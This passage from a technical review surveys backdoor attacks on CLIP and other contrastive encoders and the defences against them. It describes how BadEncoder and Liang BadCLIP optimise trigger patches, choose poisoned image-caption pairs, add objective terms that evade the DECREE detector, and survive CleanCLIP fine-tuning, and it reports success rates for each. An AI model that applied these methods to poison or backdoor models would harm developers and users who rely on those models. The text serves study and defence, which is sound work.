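| Trained | SVHN, digit one | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
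| Zero-shot | GTSRB, stop sign | 29.83% | 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| Zero-shot | STL10, truck | 94.60% | 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
| Zero-shot | SVHN, digit zero | 11.73% | 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

The ASR is above 99% in all six results, but some are more informative than others. Zero-shot CLIP classifies house numbers with 11.73% accuracy, barely better than guessing among ten digits, and the clean model already classified more than half of the triggered images as "zero". Such an inaccurate classifier is unlikely to be deployed, so its 100% ASR adds little evidence. STL10 is the best zero-shot test because the classifier works well there and the baseline ASR is at chance. Accuracy also falls most on STL10, by 1.8 points, compared with at most 0.4 for the trained classifiers. This may be because a trained classifier can adapt to small shifts in the embeddings, whereas zero-shot classification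 relies on fixed class texts.

These results cover classification only. In a later reproduction, Xiang and colleagues found that the backdoor nearly vanished when they used the altered encoder for image-text retrieval.

One encoder can carry several backdoors, each with its own trigger and reference image. Jia and colleagues tested this with white, green and purple squares in different positions. When they targeted "airplane", "horse" and "truck" at once on STL10, each ASR was at least 99.7%, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. In another test they attacked three datasets at once, with ASRs of 93.35% on GTSRB and 100% on both SVHN and STL10. Both tests used the small encoder trained on CIFAR10, so it is still unclear how many backdoors CLIP could hold.

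### How much data the attack needs

BadEncoder's main practical limit is the set of unlabelled images. Bai and colleagues tested this in their comparison with Bai BadCLIP by running BadEncoder on CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and varying the unlabelled images. They trained a classifier on 16 labelled STL10 photos per class, with "truck" as the target class.

| Extra images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
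|---|---|---|
| 50,000 from STL10 | 94.83% | 99.96% |
| 5,000 from STL10 | 94.74% | 92.47% |
| 1,000 from STL10 | 94.01% | 17.39% |
| 5,000 from SVHN | 91.33% | 11.45% |

With ten classes, 11.45% is roughly what chance would give, so the attack with house numbers failed. This is probably because pictures of digits vary too little to teach the encoder that the white square overrides any content. They also do little to keep the embeddings of other photos unchanged, which would explain the lower clean accuracy.

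Bai and colleagues conclude that BadEncoder needs many extra images from a source similar to the victim's data. The need for many images is better supported than the need for similarity. Jia and colleagues attacked CLIP using CIFAR10, a set of animal and vehicle images, and still achieved an ASR above 99% on traffic signs (GTSRB) and house numbers (SVHN). On their small encoder, 10,000 photos of food gave an ASR of 98.15% on STL10, 93.27% on GTSRB and 84.80% on SVHN. Unrelated images can therefore work if there are enough of them and they are varied.

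The number of extra images may matter partly because it changes how long the encoder trains. Jia and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the extra images. Bai and colleagues say they used the original settings, which suggests they did the same. If so, their run with 1,000 images updated the encoder only a fiftieth as many times as their run with 50,000.

The limit is no obstacle for someone who republishes an encoder, because CIFAR10's 50,000 training images are free to download. It matters more for an attacker who has only a few photos per class from a customer, the situation Bai BadCLIP addresses. Bai and colleagues also object that BadEncoder cannot extend to new classes, because its classifier is specific to one task. This objection applies to trained classifiers but not to zero-shot ones, which have no task-specific component.

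### Why checking the classifier is not enough

When BadEncoder appeared, most backdoor detectors examined classifiers. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign every image to a given class. It does this for each class and reports a backdoor if one class needs an unusually small patch, defined as an anomaly index above 2. Jia and colleagues ran it on classifiers that had inherited the backdoor and got indices between 1.25 and 1.94.

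BadEncoder also tests MNTD, which trains a second model to tell clean networks from tampered ones. MNTD did no better than guessing on the classifiers. Its accuracy was 52% when adapted to encoders, but that test included only six encoders. PatchGuard, which limits the influence of any small image region, cut the attack success rate to between 46% and 60% but could not guarantee a correct answer on any test image.

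*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports slightly more success with Neural Cleanse. For an encoder with the digit "one" as its target, the anomaly index was 2.18 on an SVHN classifier, compared with the 1.34 that Jia and colleagues measured in a similar test. But the STL10 and GTSRB classifiers built on the same encoder were not flagged, with indices of 1.23 and 1.49. A defender would therefore have to guess which task the attacker was targeting, and a zero-shot system has no trained classifier to examine.

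### DECREE: looking for a small pattern that makes all images look alike

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, was the first method for detecting backdoors in the encoder itself. It relies on a side effect of $L_0$, which moves triggered images toward the same reference embedding and so also brings them close to one another. In a backdoored encoder, random CIFAR10 images had an average similarity of 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29.

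The attacker cannot avoid this side effect while keeping every triggered image very close to the reference. Let $v_1,\dots,v_N$ be the embeddings of triggered images and $\hat r$ that of the reference, all scaled to length 1. Let $\bar v$ be the mean of the $v_p$, and $c$ their average similarity to the reference. Then

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}v_p\cdot v_q=\|\bar v\|^2\ \ge\ (\bar v\cdot\hat r)^2=c^2.$$

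An average similarity of 0.99 to the reference therefore forces an average of at least 0.98 among the triggered images themselves.

A defender does not know the trigger, so DECREE searches for one. It lays a pattern $t$ over clean images through a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern replaces each pixel. Gradient descent then looks for the smallest mask that makes the encoder's outputs collapse together:

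$$\min_{m,t}\|m\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(f'(x'_p),f'(x'_q)\big)>0.99,$$

where $x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,t$ is the covered image. In a clean encoder, the pattern has to hide much of each image before they all look alike. In a backdoored one, the encoder already has a shortcut, and a small pattern that resembles part of the trigger is enough.

The search needs no labels or knowledge of the target class. It needs some clean images, but Feng and colleagues got nearly the same score with 50 as with 1,000, and images from another dataset also worked. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds.

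DECREE's score, called the PL1-norm, is the size of the mask divided by the largest possible size, which is 150,528 for a 224×224 image with three colour channels. A score below 0.1 counts as suspicious. Liang and colleagues ran DECREE on several versions of CLIP. The clean encoder needed a mask of size 25,205, a score of 0.167, while the BadEncoder version needed one of size 8,060, a score of 0.054. The recovered pattern was spread over the whole image for the clean encoder and clustered in one area for the backdoored one. Although Carlini and Terzis's attack poisons the training data, it also scored 0.054, because it too gives all patched images similar embeddings.

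The 0.1 threshold is a rule of thumb. Feng and colleagues reason that a trigger covering more than a fifth of the image would be too conspicuous to use, and that the recovered pattern is usually smaller than the real trigger because the encoder learns only part of it. White squares covering between 2.4% and 19.1% of the image scored from 0.012 to 0.049. Green and purple squares came much closer to the threshold, at about 0.08.

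DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. It detected all 36 CLIP encoders with a BadEncoder-style backdoor. The three it missed were CLIP encoders that Feng and colleagues had backdoored with Carlini and Terzis's method, where the target is a set of differently worded captions and the embeddings of triggered images cluster less tightly.

### Getting past DECREE, and checking inputs instead

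An attacker who knows about DECREE can add a term to the objective that pushes triggered images apart. Feng and colleagues tried this on small encoders, with STL10 as the victim's task:

| Weight of the added term | ASR | DECREE score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.73% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 93.60% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 69.90% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 31.00% | 0.276 |

Evading detection lowered the attack's ASR by about 30 points. The inequality above explains why evasion tends to reduce ASR, since spreading out the triggered images limits how close they can be to the reference on average. An attack can still evade detection and succeed, because triggered images only have to be closer to "truck" than to the classifier's other classes. Liang BadCLIP later passed DECREE with a score of 0.136 and a high ASR.

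DECREE also assumes a patch. It missed CTRL, an attack whose faint trigger covers the whole image, giving it a score of about 0.23. But when Feng and colleagues replaced BadEncoder's white square with either of two image-wide triggers that vary from image to image, the ASR was about 10%, no better than chance. They suggest that the encoder needs a distinct, constant feature to link to the target.

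Newer defences check each input instead of inspecting the encoder once. BackdoorIDS, from March 2026, covers more and more of an image with blank patches and tracks how its embedding changes. A clean image's embedding drifts gradually, while a triggered image's embedding barely moves until enough of the trigger is covered, then jumps. On a small encoder with BadEncoder's backdoor, this method cut the ASR from 99.48% to 4.53%. It also cut accuracy from 79.11% to 65.69%, because it rejected about one clean image in six.

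*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder's output with the outputs of trusted public encoders on the same image. Large encoders tend to represent the same images as similar, even when different groups trained them. If the trusted encoders place a photo among dogs and the suspect one places it among trucks, the mismatch suggests tampering. The method needs no labels or examples of the trigger, but it does need encoders that the defender already trusts. A developer who has those may have little reason to use the suspect encoder, unless it does something the trusted ones cannot.

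## Liang BadCLIP, a patch optimised to survive defences

In 2023, a developer who suspected a backdoor in a downloaded CLIP model could scan the image encoder with DECREE or fine-tune the whole model with CleanCLIP. Both defences worked well against most attacks of the time, and Liang and colleagues designed Liang BadCLIP to evade both. Carlini and Terzis, and Jia and colleagues, had trained the model to respond to an arbitrary pattern, such as a white square. Liang and colleagues first optimise the pattern on a clean CLIP, so that patched images already lie closer to the target class, and then plant the backdoor. Planting it should then change the model less, which leaves less for fine-tuning on clean data to correct.

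### What the Bayesian argument proves

Liang and colleagues start from two claims about defences. A backdoor is easy to detect if planting it moves the model's weights a long way, and easy to erase if the poisoned pairs conflict with the clean pairs a defender uses for fine-tuning. They draw both claims from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a set of weights in the light of data. Let $\Theta$ be the weights, $D_1$ the poisoned dataset and $D_2$ the defender's clean one. Slightly simplified, their formula is

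$$P(\Theta\mid D_1,D_2)\ \propto\ P(D_2\mid\Theta)\,P(D_1\mid\Theta)\,P(\Theta).$$

Here $P(\Theta)$ represents what the model learned in pre-training, and each of the other two factors is large when the weights fit its data. Liang and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs poisoned data that the model can fit without moving far from its pre-trained weights. The poisoned data should also resemble clean data closely enough for the same weights to fit both.

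This is sensible advice, but the formula doesn't establish it. The formula has no term for a detector, so it can't show how far the weights may move before a defender notices. DECREE also doesn't compare weights with a clean copy. The formula describes a learner that weighs all its data together, whereas a real fine-tuning run takes steps on the clean pairs alone, which is why fine-tuning can make a model forget a backdoor.

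The supplementary material to Liang BadCLIP contains a theorem about forgetting. Write $L_c$ for the loss on clean pairs and $L_b$ for the loss on poisoned ones. One step of clean fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights to $\Theta'=\Theta-\eta\nabla L_c(\Theta)$, and to first order

$$L_b(\Theta')\approx L_b(\Theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_b(\Theta)\cdot\nabla L_c(\Theta).$$

If the two gradients don't point in opposing directions, their product is at least zero, and the step does not weaken the backdoor. The algebra is correct, but the proof assumes the important part, that the gradients don't oppose each other. Liang and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that their poisoned pairs resemble real pairs of the target class. The result also covers only one small step, while one pass through 100,000 clean pairs in batches of 64 takes more than 1,500 steps.

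Liang and several co-authors later measured these gradients in *BadCLIP++*, the paper on this attack's successor. For Liang BadCLIP, the average cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients was −0.0014, and it was positive in only 42.2% of cases, so the assumption failed more often than it held. On average the gradients were almost at right angles, which means a typical step of clean fine-tuning would neither strengthen nor weaken the backdoor much. This could help explain why the backdoor survives, but there is no equivalent measurement for a plain patch, and gradients in models with millions of weights are often nearly at right angles.

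### Optimising the patch

The attacker keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adjusts only the pixels of the patch. Let $x_i\oplus e$ be an image $x_i$ with patch $e$ on it, $t_i^*$ a caption about bananas, and $t_j$ the captions in the batch. The text term is

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{s(x_i\oplus e,\,t_i^*)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_i\oplus e,\,t_j)/\tau}}.$$

This is half of CLIP's own contrastive loss, with a banana caption in place of the correct one. Normal training lowers the loss by updating the encoders, but here the attacker updates the patch instead, until a patched photo of a dog scores higher with "bananas on a tree" and lower with the other captions.

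Liang and colleagues describe the ideal trigger as a pattern that misleads the original model without any change to its weights. Such a pattern would be an adversarial patch, and no backdoor would be needed. In practice, they still train the model on poisoned pairs after optimising the patch.

A second term works on images alone. Let $d_+$ be the total distance between the embeddings of the patched images and those of real banana photos, and $d_-$ the total distance between the patched images and their own originals. The full objective for the patch is

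$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\lambda_1\max\big(0,\ d_+-\lambda_2d_-+m\big).$$

Minimising it moves a patched dog photo towards bananas and away from the dog it shows. With $\lambda_2=1$, the value Liang and colleagues used, the image term has no further effect once the patched images are closer to bananas than to their originals by the margin $m$.

The image term is meant to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. A defender's clean data probably include some banana photos with banana captions, and fine-tuning on them strengthens the match between the word "banana" and the region of the embedding space where banana photos lie. If the patched images lie in the same region, fine-tuning also helps keep them there, which it would not do for images marked with an arbitrary white square.

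Liang and colleagues also randomly altered images and captions while optimising the patch, using AutoAugment for the images and a word-editing method called EDA for the captions. CleanCLIP uses the same two tools for its within-modality losses, so the patch had to work under the kind of distortion the defence would later apply.

### Choosing the images and captions to poison

After optimising the patch, Liang and colleagues put it in the centre of 1,500 images and gave the images real captions that mention bananas, such as "cheerful baby is eating a banana". Most of the attacks they compared theirs with used stock phrases like "a photo of a large banana", which vary less.

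The attack uses three equal groups of images. Boundary images show something else but already score highly for "banana" in the clean model. Farthest images have the lowest banana scores, and the third group is random. The mix is meant to teach the model to associate the patch with "banana" on every kind of image.

In a test with a simpler version of the patch, the mixture worked better than any single group. The ASR after CleanCLIP was 78.44% with the mixture, 72.53% with random images only, 59.58% with farthest images only and 24.54% with boundary images only. Boundary images may do worst because they already look a little like the target, so the encoder can fit them partly by their content and learns less about the patch.

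The victim model was OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Liang and colleagues trained it further on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, 1,500 of which (0.3%) were poisoned. They used the ordinary contrastive loss, so someone else training on the same data could plant the backdoor unknowingly. The patch measured 16×16 pixels. Smaller patches worked less well and larger ones worked no better, which matches what Carlini and Terzis found for a plain checkerboard. The ASR rose with the number of poisoned pairs up to 1,500.

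### Results after fine-tuning

Liang and colleagues tested zero-shot classification on ImageNet before and after two kinds of clean fine-tuning. The plain patch in the table is a square of random noise. TrojVQA is an older attack on systems that answer questions about images. It also optimises a patch, but towards a single sentence, and it needs a trigger word in the text.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR after CleanCLIP |
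|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 96.34% | 64.52% | 17.13% |
| Noise blended into the whole image | 97.69% | 57.85% | 18.43% |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 80.38% | 30.89% | 21.72% |
| TrojVQA | 98.21% | 84.50% | 44.30% |
| Liang BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |

Without a defence, an optimised patch has almost no advantage over random noise. After CleanCLIP, its attack success rate is 72 points higher than the plain patch's and 45 points higher than TrojVQA's. Clean accuracy was 58.60% with the backdoor and 59.69% without it. CleanCLIP lowered these figures to 53.98% and 55.44%, a loss of about four or five points, and removed very little of the backdoor.

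The patch also survived when the defender's data came from another source. After CleanCLIP with 100,000 pairs from SBU, a set of captioned photos, the optimised patch had an ASR of 87.21%, compared with 10.51% for the plain patch. With 85,000 pairs from COCO, another captioned set, the optimised patch's ASR was 79.96%. Changing the test images made little difference, as the ASR after CleanCLIP was between 90% and 97% on four variants of ImageNet, including one made of sketches and another of artworks and cartoons.

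In another test, the defender had access to the poisoned dataset, used clean CLIP to rank pairs by how suspicious they looked, discarded the top 2,000, and trained on the rest. A perfect ranking would have removed all 1,500 poisoned pairs, but the attack still reached an ASR of 89.03%, compared with 70.01% for the plain patch. The optimised patch is harder to detect this way because it makes the image fit its false caption better, so the pair looks more like a correctly captioned one.

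### How much depends on CleanCLIP's settings

The 89.60% figure overstates how well the backdoor resists CleanCLIP. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) ran CleanCLIP on the poisoned model that Liang and colleagues had released, using 250,000 clean pairs and new training settings. They had tuned those settings on a different attack, which uses a patch of coloured stripes. The ASR fell to 40.1%, while accuracy was 53.8%, nearly the same as in the original test.

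The extra data may account for part of the difference. The main BadCLIP paper lists 100,000 clean pairs for CleanCLIP, but its supplement lists 10,000, and this defence depends heavily on the number. Still, a defender can more than halve the ASR with almost no further loss of accuracy. The backdoor remained a threat in retrieval, where 62.6% of the patched images retrieved the target among their top five captions.

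Singh and colleagues also tested ViT-B/32, a Vision Transformer version of CLIP. They optimised a new patch with Liang's code and poisoned the model using their own training schedule. CleanCLIP cut the ASR from 95.0% to 19.6%, so the resistance seen with ResNet-50 did not carry over.

Their results with a striped patch make it unclear whether optimisation is needed. The patch consists of lines in random colours and was not fitted to a model. On ResNet-50, its ASR after the same version of CleanCLIP was 62.3% with 0.5% of the data poisoned, and about 40% with 0.25% poisoned. The second figure is the fairer comparison with Liang BadCLIP, which poisons 0.3% of the data and has an ASR of 40.1%. On ViT-B/32, the striped patch kept an ASR of 86.8%, far above that of the optimised patch.

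Singh and colleagues suggest that CleanCLIP easily removes random noise because its image alterations include something similar, and that stripes survive because they don't resemble those alterations. If so, the plain noise patch was unusually easy to remove, and the gap between 17.13% and 89.60% is weaker evidence for the effect of optimisation than it seems. *Neural Antidote* (2025), a defence paper, also found both ordinary fine-tuning and CleanCLIP severely limited against Liang BadCLIP, so the original result is not isolated, though it depends heavily on how the defender trains.

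### Why DECREE missed it

DECREE gave Liang BadCLIP a score of 0.136, above its threshold of 0.1 and not far from the clean encoder's 0.167. The pattern DECREE recovered was spread over the whole image, as with a clean model. The other attacks in this test scored between 0.017 and 0.054.

Liang and colleagues attribute the high score to the small change that their patch requires in the weights. Their supplement gives the size of DECREE's mask for several simpler versions of the patch, which use only the text term. The scores below are each mask's size divided by the largest possible size.

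| Captions used for the target | DECREE score | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 0.046 | 60.96% |
| Stock phrases, with random word changes | 0.128 | 68.10% |
| Natural captions | 0.095 | 72.53% |
| Natural captions, with random changes to words and images | 0.194 | 74.47% |

Without the random changes, the model scores below DECREE's threshold with either kind of caption, so DECREE would have flagged it. The changes raise this score far more than they raise resistance to CleanCLIP, so the attack's ability to evade DECREE and its ability to survive CleanCLIP seem to come from partly different features of its design.

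The last row is also evidence against the explanation based on small weight changes. Its backdoored model scores higher than the clean model, whose weights did not change at all. DECREE's score must therefore depend on something besides the distance between the weights.

Liang and colleagues report only one score for the full attack. In a later test in *BadCLIP++*, DECREE detected Liang BadCLIP 30% of the time and a plain patch 80% of the time, which supports the claim that the optimised patch is harder to detect. But the same test detected BadEncoder only 20% of the time, whereas Feng and colleagues had detected every CLIP encoder with a BadEncoder-style backdoor, so the later version of DECREE may have been less sensitive.

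### The linear probe

Poisoning through captions normally has little effect on a linear probe. When Liang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen image encoder's features, using 50,000 clean ImageNet photos, the plain patch produced "banana" 0.18% of the time, and the other older attacks did no better. Liang BadCLIP produced it 99.14% of the time, and 66.40% after the CleanCLIP defence.

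The image term is a likely explanation. An ordinary poisoned pair pulls the patched image towards banana captions, which is enough for zero-shot classification. A linear probe, however, learns where banana photos lie, and a patched image can be close to the captions but outside that region. Liang and colleagues optimise their patch towards the photos as well as the captions. They did not run the probe with the image term removed, so this explanation remains an inference.

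The later test in *BadCLIP++* gives 76.00% for the same result. That is still far above the plain patch's 0.19%, but it makes the near-perfect original figure less certain.

### Which part of the design contributes most

Liang and colleagues built up the attack in stages and measured how well each version survived CleanCLIP.

| Version | ASR, no defence | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| TrojVQA, for comparison | 98.21% | 44.30% |
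| Text term only | 98.52% | 74.47% |
| Image term only | 97.17% | 65.24% |
| Both terms | 98.62% | 87.56% |
| Both terms and the mixture of images | 98.81% | 89.60% |

The text term contributes most. Removing it from the version with both terms lowers attack success after CleanCLIP by 22 points, while removing the image term lowers it by 13. Both drops are large, which suggests that the terms contribute in different ways. Within the image term, pushing patched images away from their originals as well as pulling them towards bananas added 7 points over pulling alone.

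Choosing which images to poison adds only 2 points to the ASR once both terms are in place. This may be chance, since the ASR had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across three runs of Singh and colleagues' own defence against this attack.

Part of the text term's advantage comes from the captions. In the DECREE comparison above, replacing stock phrases with natural captions raised the ASR after CleanCLIP from 60.96% to 72.53%. The plain patch had only stock phrases and appeared in random positions, while Liang's patch stayed in the centre. A plain patch with natural captions and a fixed position would have been a fairer test of what optimising the pixels adds.

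### Limits of the evidence

The main experiments all use "banana" as the target. Bananas have a distinctive colour and texture, which a small patch may imitate more easily than, for example, the features that distinguish two breeds of dog. It is not yet known how much the benefit of optimisation varies between classes.

To compute the patch, the attacker also needs white-box access to a CLIP model, meaning its weights and structure. This is easy to get, since OpenAI published several versions, but the main experiments use the same model for optimising the patch and for the poisoning that follows. An attacker who only poisons a dataset would have to guess which model someone will train on it. The *BadCLIP++* tests suggest that the attack can still work if the guess is wrong. Poisoned pairs prepared with the ResNet-50 version gave an ASR of 89.26% on ViT-B/32, and between 72.86% and 82.80%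 on three image-text models that are not versions of CLIP.

The experiments were also limited in scale. Liang and colleagues planted their backdoor by briefly retraining a finished model on 500,000 pairs, about one eight-hundredth of the data that OpenAI used to train CLIP. They did not test whether the optimised patch keeps its advantage when a model learns from poisoned data from the start. The clean fine-tuning was small too. The type of fine-tuning also matters, since CleanerCLIP, a later relative of CleanCLIP, cut the ASR to 1.61% in the *BadCLIP++* tests.

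All these results come from digital images, in which every pixel of the patch is exactly as the attacker designed it. When Liang and his later co-authors tested the triggers on real objects, with printing errors and changes in angle and lighting, Liang BadCLIP's ASR was 0%, compared with 17.86% for the plain patch.

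## Detecting and removing optimised triggers

Many backdoor defences for ordinary image classifiers existed before anyone attacked CLIP, but most work poorly on contrastive models. Defences against optimised triggers such as those in Liang BadCLIP are therefore based on how CLIP itself behaves. They differ mainly in what the defender needs. Some require the model's weights and clean images, some require a second model, and one requires only the embeddings that a hosted CLIP returns.

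### Why defences built for classifiers transfer badly

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) planted similar backdoors in ordinary classifiers and in three contrastive models, SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. The contrastive models learn from images alone, by making the embeddings of two altered copies of the same photo more similar. In most tests the attacker put the trigger on 1% of the training images, all from the target class.

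Many defences for classifiers rely on two differences between poisoned and clean images. The loss on poisoned images drops early in training, because a classifier learns a simple, fixed trigger much faster than the varied appearance of real objects. Poisoned images also form their own cluster in the classifier's internal features, because training forces them to get the same label as clean images of the target class but doesn't force their features to be similar.

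Neither regularity held in the contrastive models. The loss fell at about the same pace on poisoned and clean images, and the two kinds overlapped in the embedding space. For MoCo on CIFAR100, about 31% of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images were poisoned, and roughly the same share came from the target class itself.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the missing labels. Without a label linking the trigger to the target class, the model can learn the link only if the poisoned image still shows the target object. The trigger connects the poisoned images to one another, and their visible content connects them to the clean images of the class. A trigger that is too strong should therefore weaken the attack, and the tests confirm this. A patch 5 pixels wide gave an ASR of 57.0% on SimCLR, while one 10 pixels wide gave 0.1%. In classifiers, a stronger trigger kept the ASR near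 100%.

Defences that depend on these regularities did much worse on SimCLR than on classifiers:

| Defence | What it looks for | Ordinary classifier | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Training images whose loss falls fastest | Found 92.8% of poisoned images | Found 2.4% |
| SCAn | A class whose features split into two groups | Found 63.0% of poisoned images | Found 28.0% |
| Neural Cleanse | A class that needs an unusually small trigger | Anomaly index 4.57 | Anomaly index 1.09 |

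The Neural Cleanse figures are for a patch, and an index above 2 counts as a detection. The other two rows are for a trigger that alters the image's frequencies. Neural Cleanse missed this trigger even in the classifier, where the index was 1.47. Pruning the 240 or so neurons that clean images activate least removed the classifier's backdoor, but in the contrastive models pruning lowered accuracy along with ASR.

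These experiments did not include CLIP, where captions change part of the explanation. The photo in a poisoned CLIP pair can show anything, not only a banana, because the caption names the target. In *InverTune*, a defence paper from February 2026, Sun, Li and colleagues plotted the image embeddings of a model backdoored with Liang BadCLIP. The triggered images formed a separate cluster instead of mixing with clean photos of the target class.

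ABL still fails on CLIP. In tests in *BadCLIP++*, a plain patch had an ASR of 96.56% after ABL. One likely reason is that ABL looks for pairs the model learns unusually fast, whereas the RoCLIP paper reports that CLIP learns poisoned pairs more slowly than clean ones. Neural Cleanse tries every class in turn as the possible target, but CLIP has no fixed list of classes, and the attacker's target may be a whole phrase.

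Two other approaches partly worked for Li and colleagues. The first was to discard the densest groups of images and retrain the model, because triggered images clustered more tightly than clean ones in SimCLR. One setting removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones, and the ASR fell to 13.3%. Another removed only 80.1% of the poisoned images, and the ASR was 43.8%. The second approach was to prune the channels that can amplify small input changes the most, which requires no data and cut the ASR to 14.3%. The density filter may not work on CLIP, where Huang and colleagues found poisoned pairs in unusually sparse neighbourhoods.

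### A few labelled images: repulsive visual prompt tuning

A company that adapts CLIP to a narrow task often has a small set of trusted, labelled photos. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) use such photos to train vectors, called visual prompts, that they insert into the later layers of the image encoder. CLIP's weights stay fixed, and the prompts amount to only 0.27% of its parameters.

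The method, RVPT, starts from a measurement. For an image $x$ and a small change $\delta$, Zhang and colleagues define perturbation resistivity as

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\delta)=\cos\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big).$$

A low value means the change moves the embedding a long way. In the deeper layers, a backdoored CLIP had much lower values than an encoder of the same type trained only on clean ImageNet photos. Zhang and colleagues argue that CLIP learned from its broad, noisy training data to record many details that the ImageNet task does not need, which gives a trigger more ways to distort the embedding.

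Ordinary prompt tuning does not fix this, because the clean photos never contain the trigger and so give the prompts no reason to suppress it. RVPT adds a second term to the usual classification loss. Let $c_i^d$ be the feature of image $i$ at layer $d$ with the prompts in place, $\sigma_i^d$ the same feature in the original backdoored encoder, and $K$ the number of layers compared. The prompts minimise

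$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_i\sum_d\cos(c_i^d,\sigma_i^d).$$

The second term pushes the features away from their original values, while the first preserves whatever helps to tell the classes apart. A response to the trigger does not help classify clean photos, so the first term does not preserve it.

Zhang and colleagues planted Liang BadCLIP with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. On ImageNet, RVPT cut its ASR from 99.83% to 2.76%, while accuracy rose from 61.33% to 61.81%. The ASR was still 89.70% after CleanCLIP and 99.70% after a linear probe, so training on clean labels was not enough by itself. RVPT cut the ASR of five older attacks to 0.11% or less. The remaining ASR may be higher for Liang BadCLIP because its optimised patch imitates features of real bananas, which the classification term preserves.

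RVPT suits a developer with one classification task better than one who wants to restore a general-purpose CLIP, because it discards what the task does not need. Zhang and colleagues designed it for Vision Transformer encoders, while Liang's main experiments used a ResNet-50.

### InverTune: reconstructing the trigger

InverTune uses more data than RVPT but does not tie the model to one task. Sun and colleagues give it the suspect model, 50,000 clean ImageNet photos and a list of possible targets, for which they use the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

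The first step identifies the target. The defender computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that causes errors on many images, against the suspect model. The backdoor is an easy route to an error, so the perturbation tends to push images towards the attacker's class. If $P_{\text{clean}}(y)$ and $P_{\text{adv}}(y)$ are the shares of images that the model assigns to class $y$ before and after the change, the suspected target is

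$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big).$$

In a model with "mushroom" as its target, the share of that class rose by 97.23 percentage points. The next largest rise, 2.13 points, was for "agaric", a type of mushroom.

InverTune then searches for a mask and a pattern, as DECREE does, but optimises them for the suspected target. The search favours patterns that bring images close to the target's text, and penalises large masks, visible changes and large shifts in the image embedding. The reconstructed pattern need not look like the real trigger as long as it activates the same backdoor. For Liang BadCLIP, it produced the target on 89.72% of images.

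Finally, the defender compares the network's activity on 64 clean images with its activity on the same images carrying the pattern. InverTune selects the neurons that react most strongly and retrains only those, for 200 steps, to respond to both versions in the same way. A second loss term keeps the similarities between clean images and their texts close to their earlier values.

On ImageNet, this cut Liang BadCLIP's ASR from 98.36% to 0.49%, and accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. In retrieval on MSCOCO, the share of triggered images with target-related text in the top ten results fell from 99.28% to 0.68%. Vision Transformers lost more accuracy. On ViT-B/16, the ASR fell to 0.09%, but accuracy fell from 66.78% to 59.80%.

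The reconstruction step is essential. When Sun and colleagues skipped it and retrained the neurons with the adversarial perturbation instead, the ASR was still 54.33%. They offer a theorem that the perturbation and the trigger are functionally equivalent in a backdoored model, but this result suggests that they are equivalent only in the class they lead to, and they seem to act differently inside the network.

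InverTune also depends on identifying the right target or a closely related one. When Sun and colleagues deliberately gave it "agaric" instead of "mushroom", the remaining ASR was 0.97%, but with "bee" it was 78.88%. A target with no near equivalent among the 1,000 classes, such as a person's name, could therefore be a problem. Attacks designed to make the trigger hard to reconstruct were less successful. One lowered the reconstructed pattern's success rate to 63.51%, but InverTune's final step still cut the real trigger's ASR to 0.01%.

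The comparisons with other defences are less certain, because their results vary widely between papers. Sun and colleagues measured an ASR of 79.36% for Liang BadCLIP after CleanCLIP on ViT-B/32, while Singh and colleagues measured 19.6%. After CleanerCLIP on ResNet-50, the figure was 21.16% in Sun's tests and 1.61% in those reported in *BadCLIP++*. InverTune's advantage over another defence may therefore depend partly on how carefully that defence was tuned.

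### Checking CLIP against a segmentation model

A defender can also compare the suspect CLIP model with a model that does not share its backdoor. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) uses a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in an image. Its method, EftCLIP, takes the objects that CLIP ranks as most likely in each image and checks whether the segmentation model finds them. If CLIP ranks "umbrella" first for a photo of a boat and the segmentation model finds no umbrella, the mismatch suggests that the photo contains a trigger.

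The output is a list of suspect labels and how often each appeared. The defender uses it to assemble a clean fine-tuning set with extra examples of those labels, then fine-tunes CLIP much as CleanCLIP does. The defender needs some images that contain the trigger to produce the list, and someone who has only downloaded a model may not have any.

The method detected 87.4% of 1,000 triggered images from CC3M, but Hossain and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for clean images. After OpenAI's CLIP was fine-tuned on 250,000 pairs, a plain patch had an ASR of 13.87%, compared with 94.60% before the defence and 17.00% after CleanCLIP. The 94.60% and 17.00% figures are the same as those in Bansal and colleagues' paper, where the target was "banana" instead of "umbrella", so the comparison with CleanCLIP may not be like for like.

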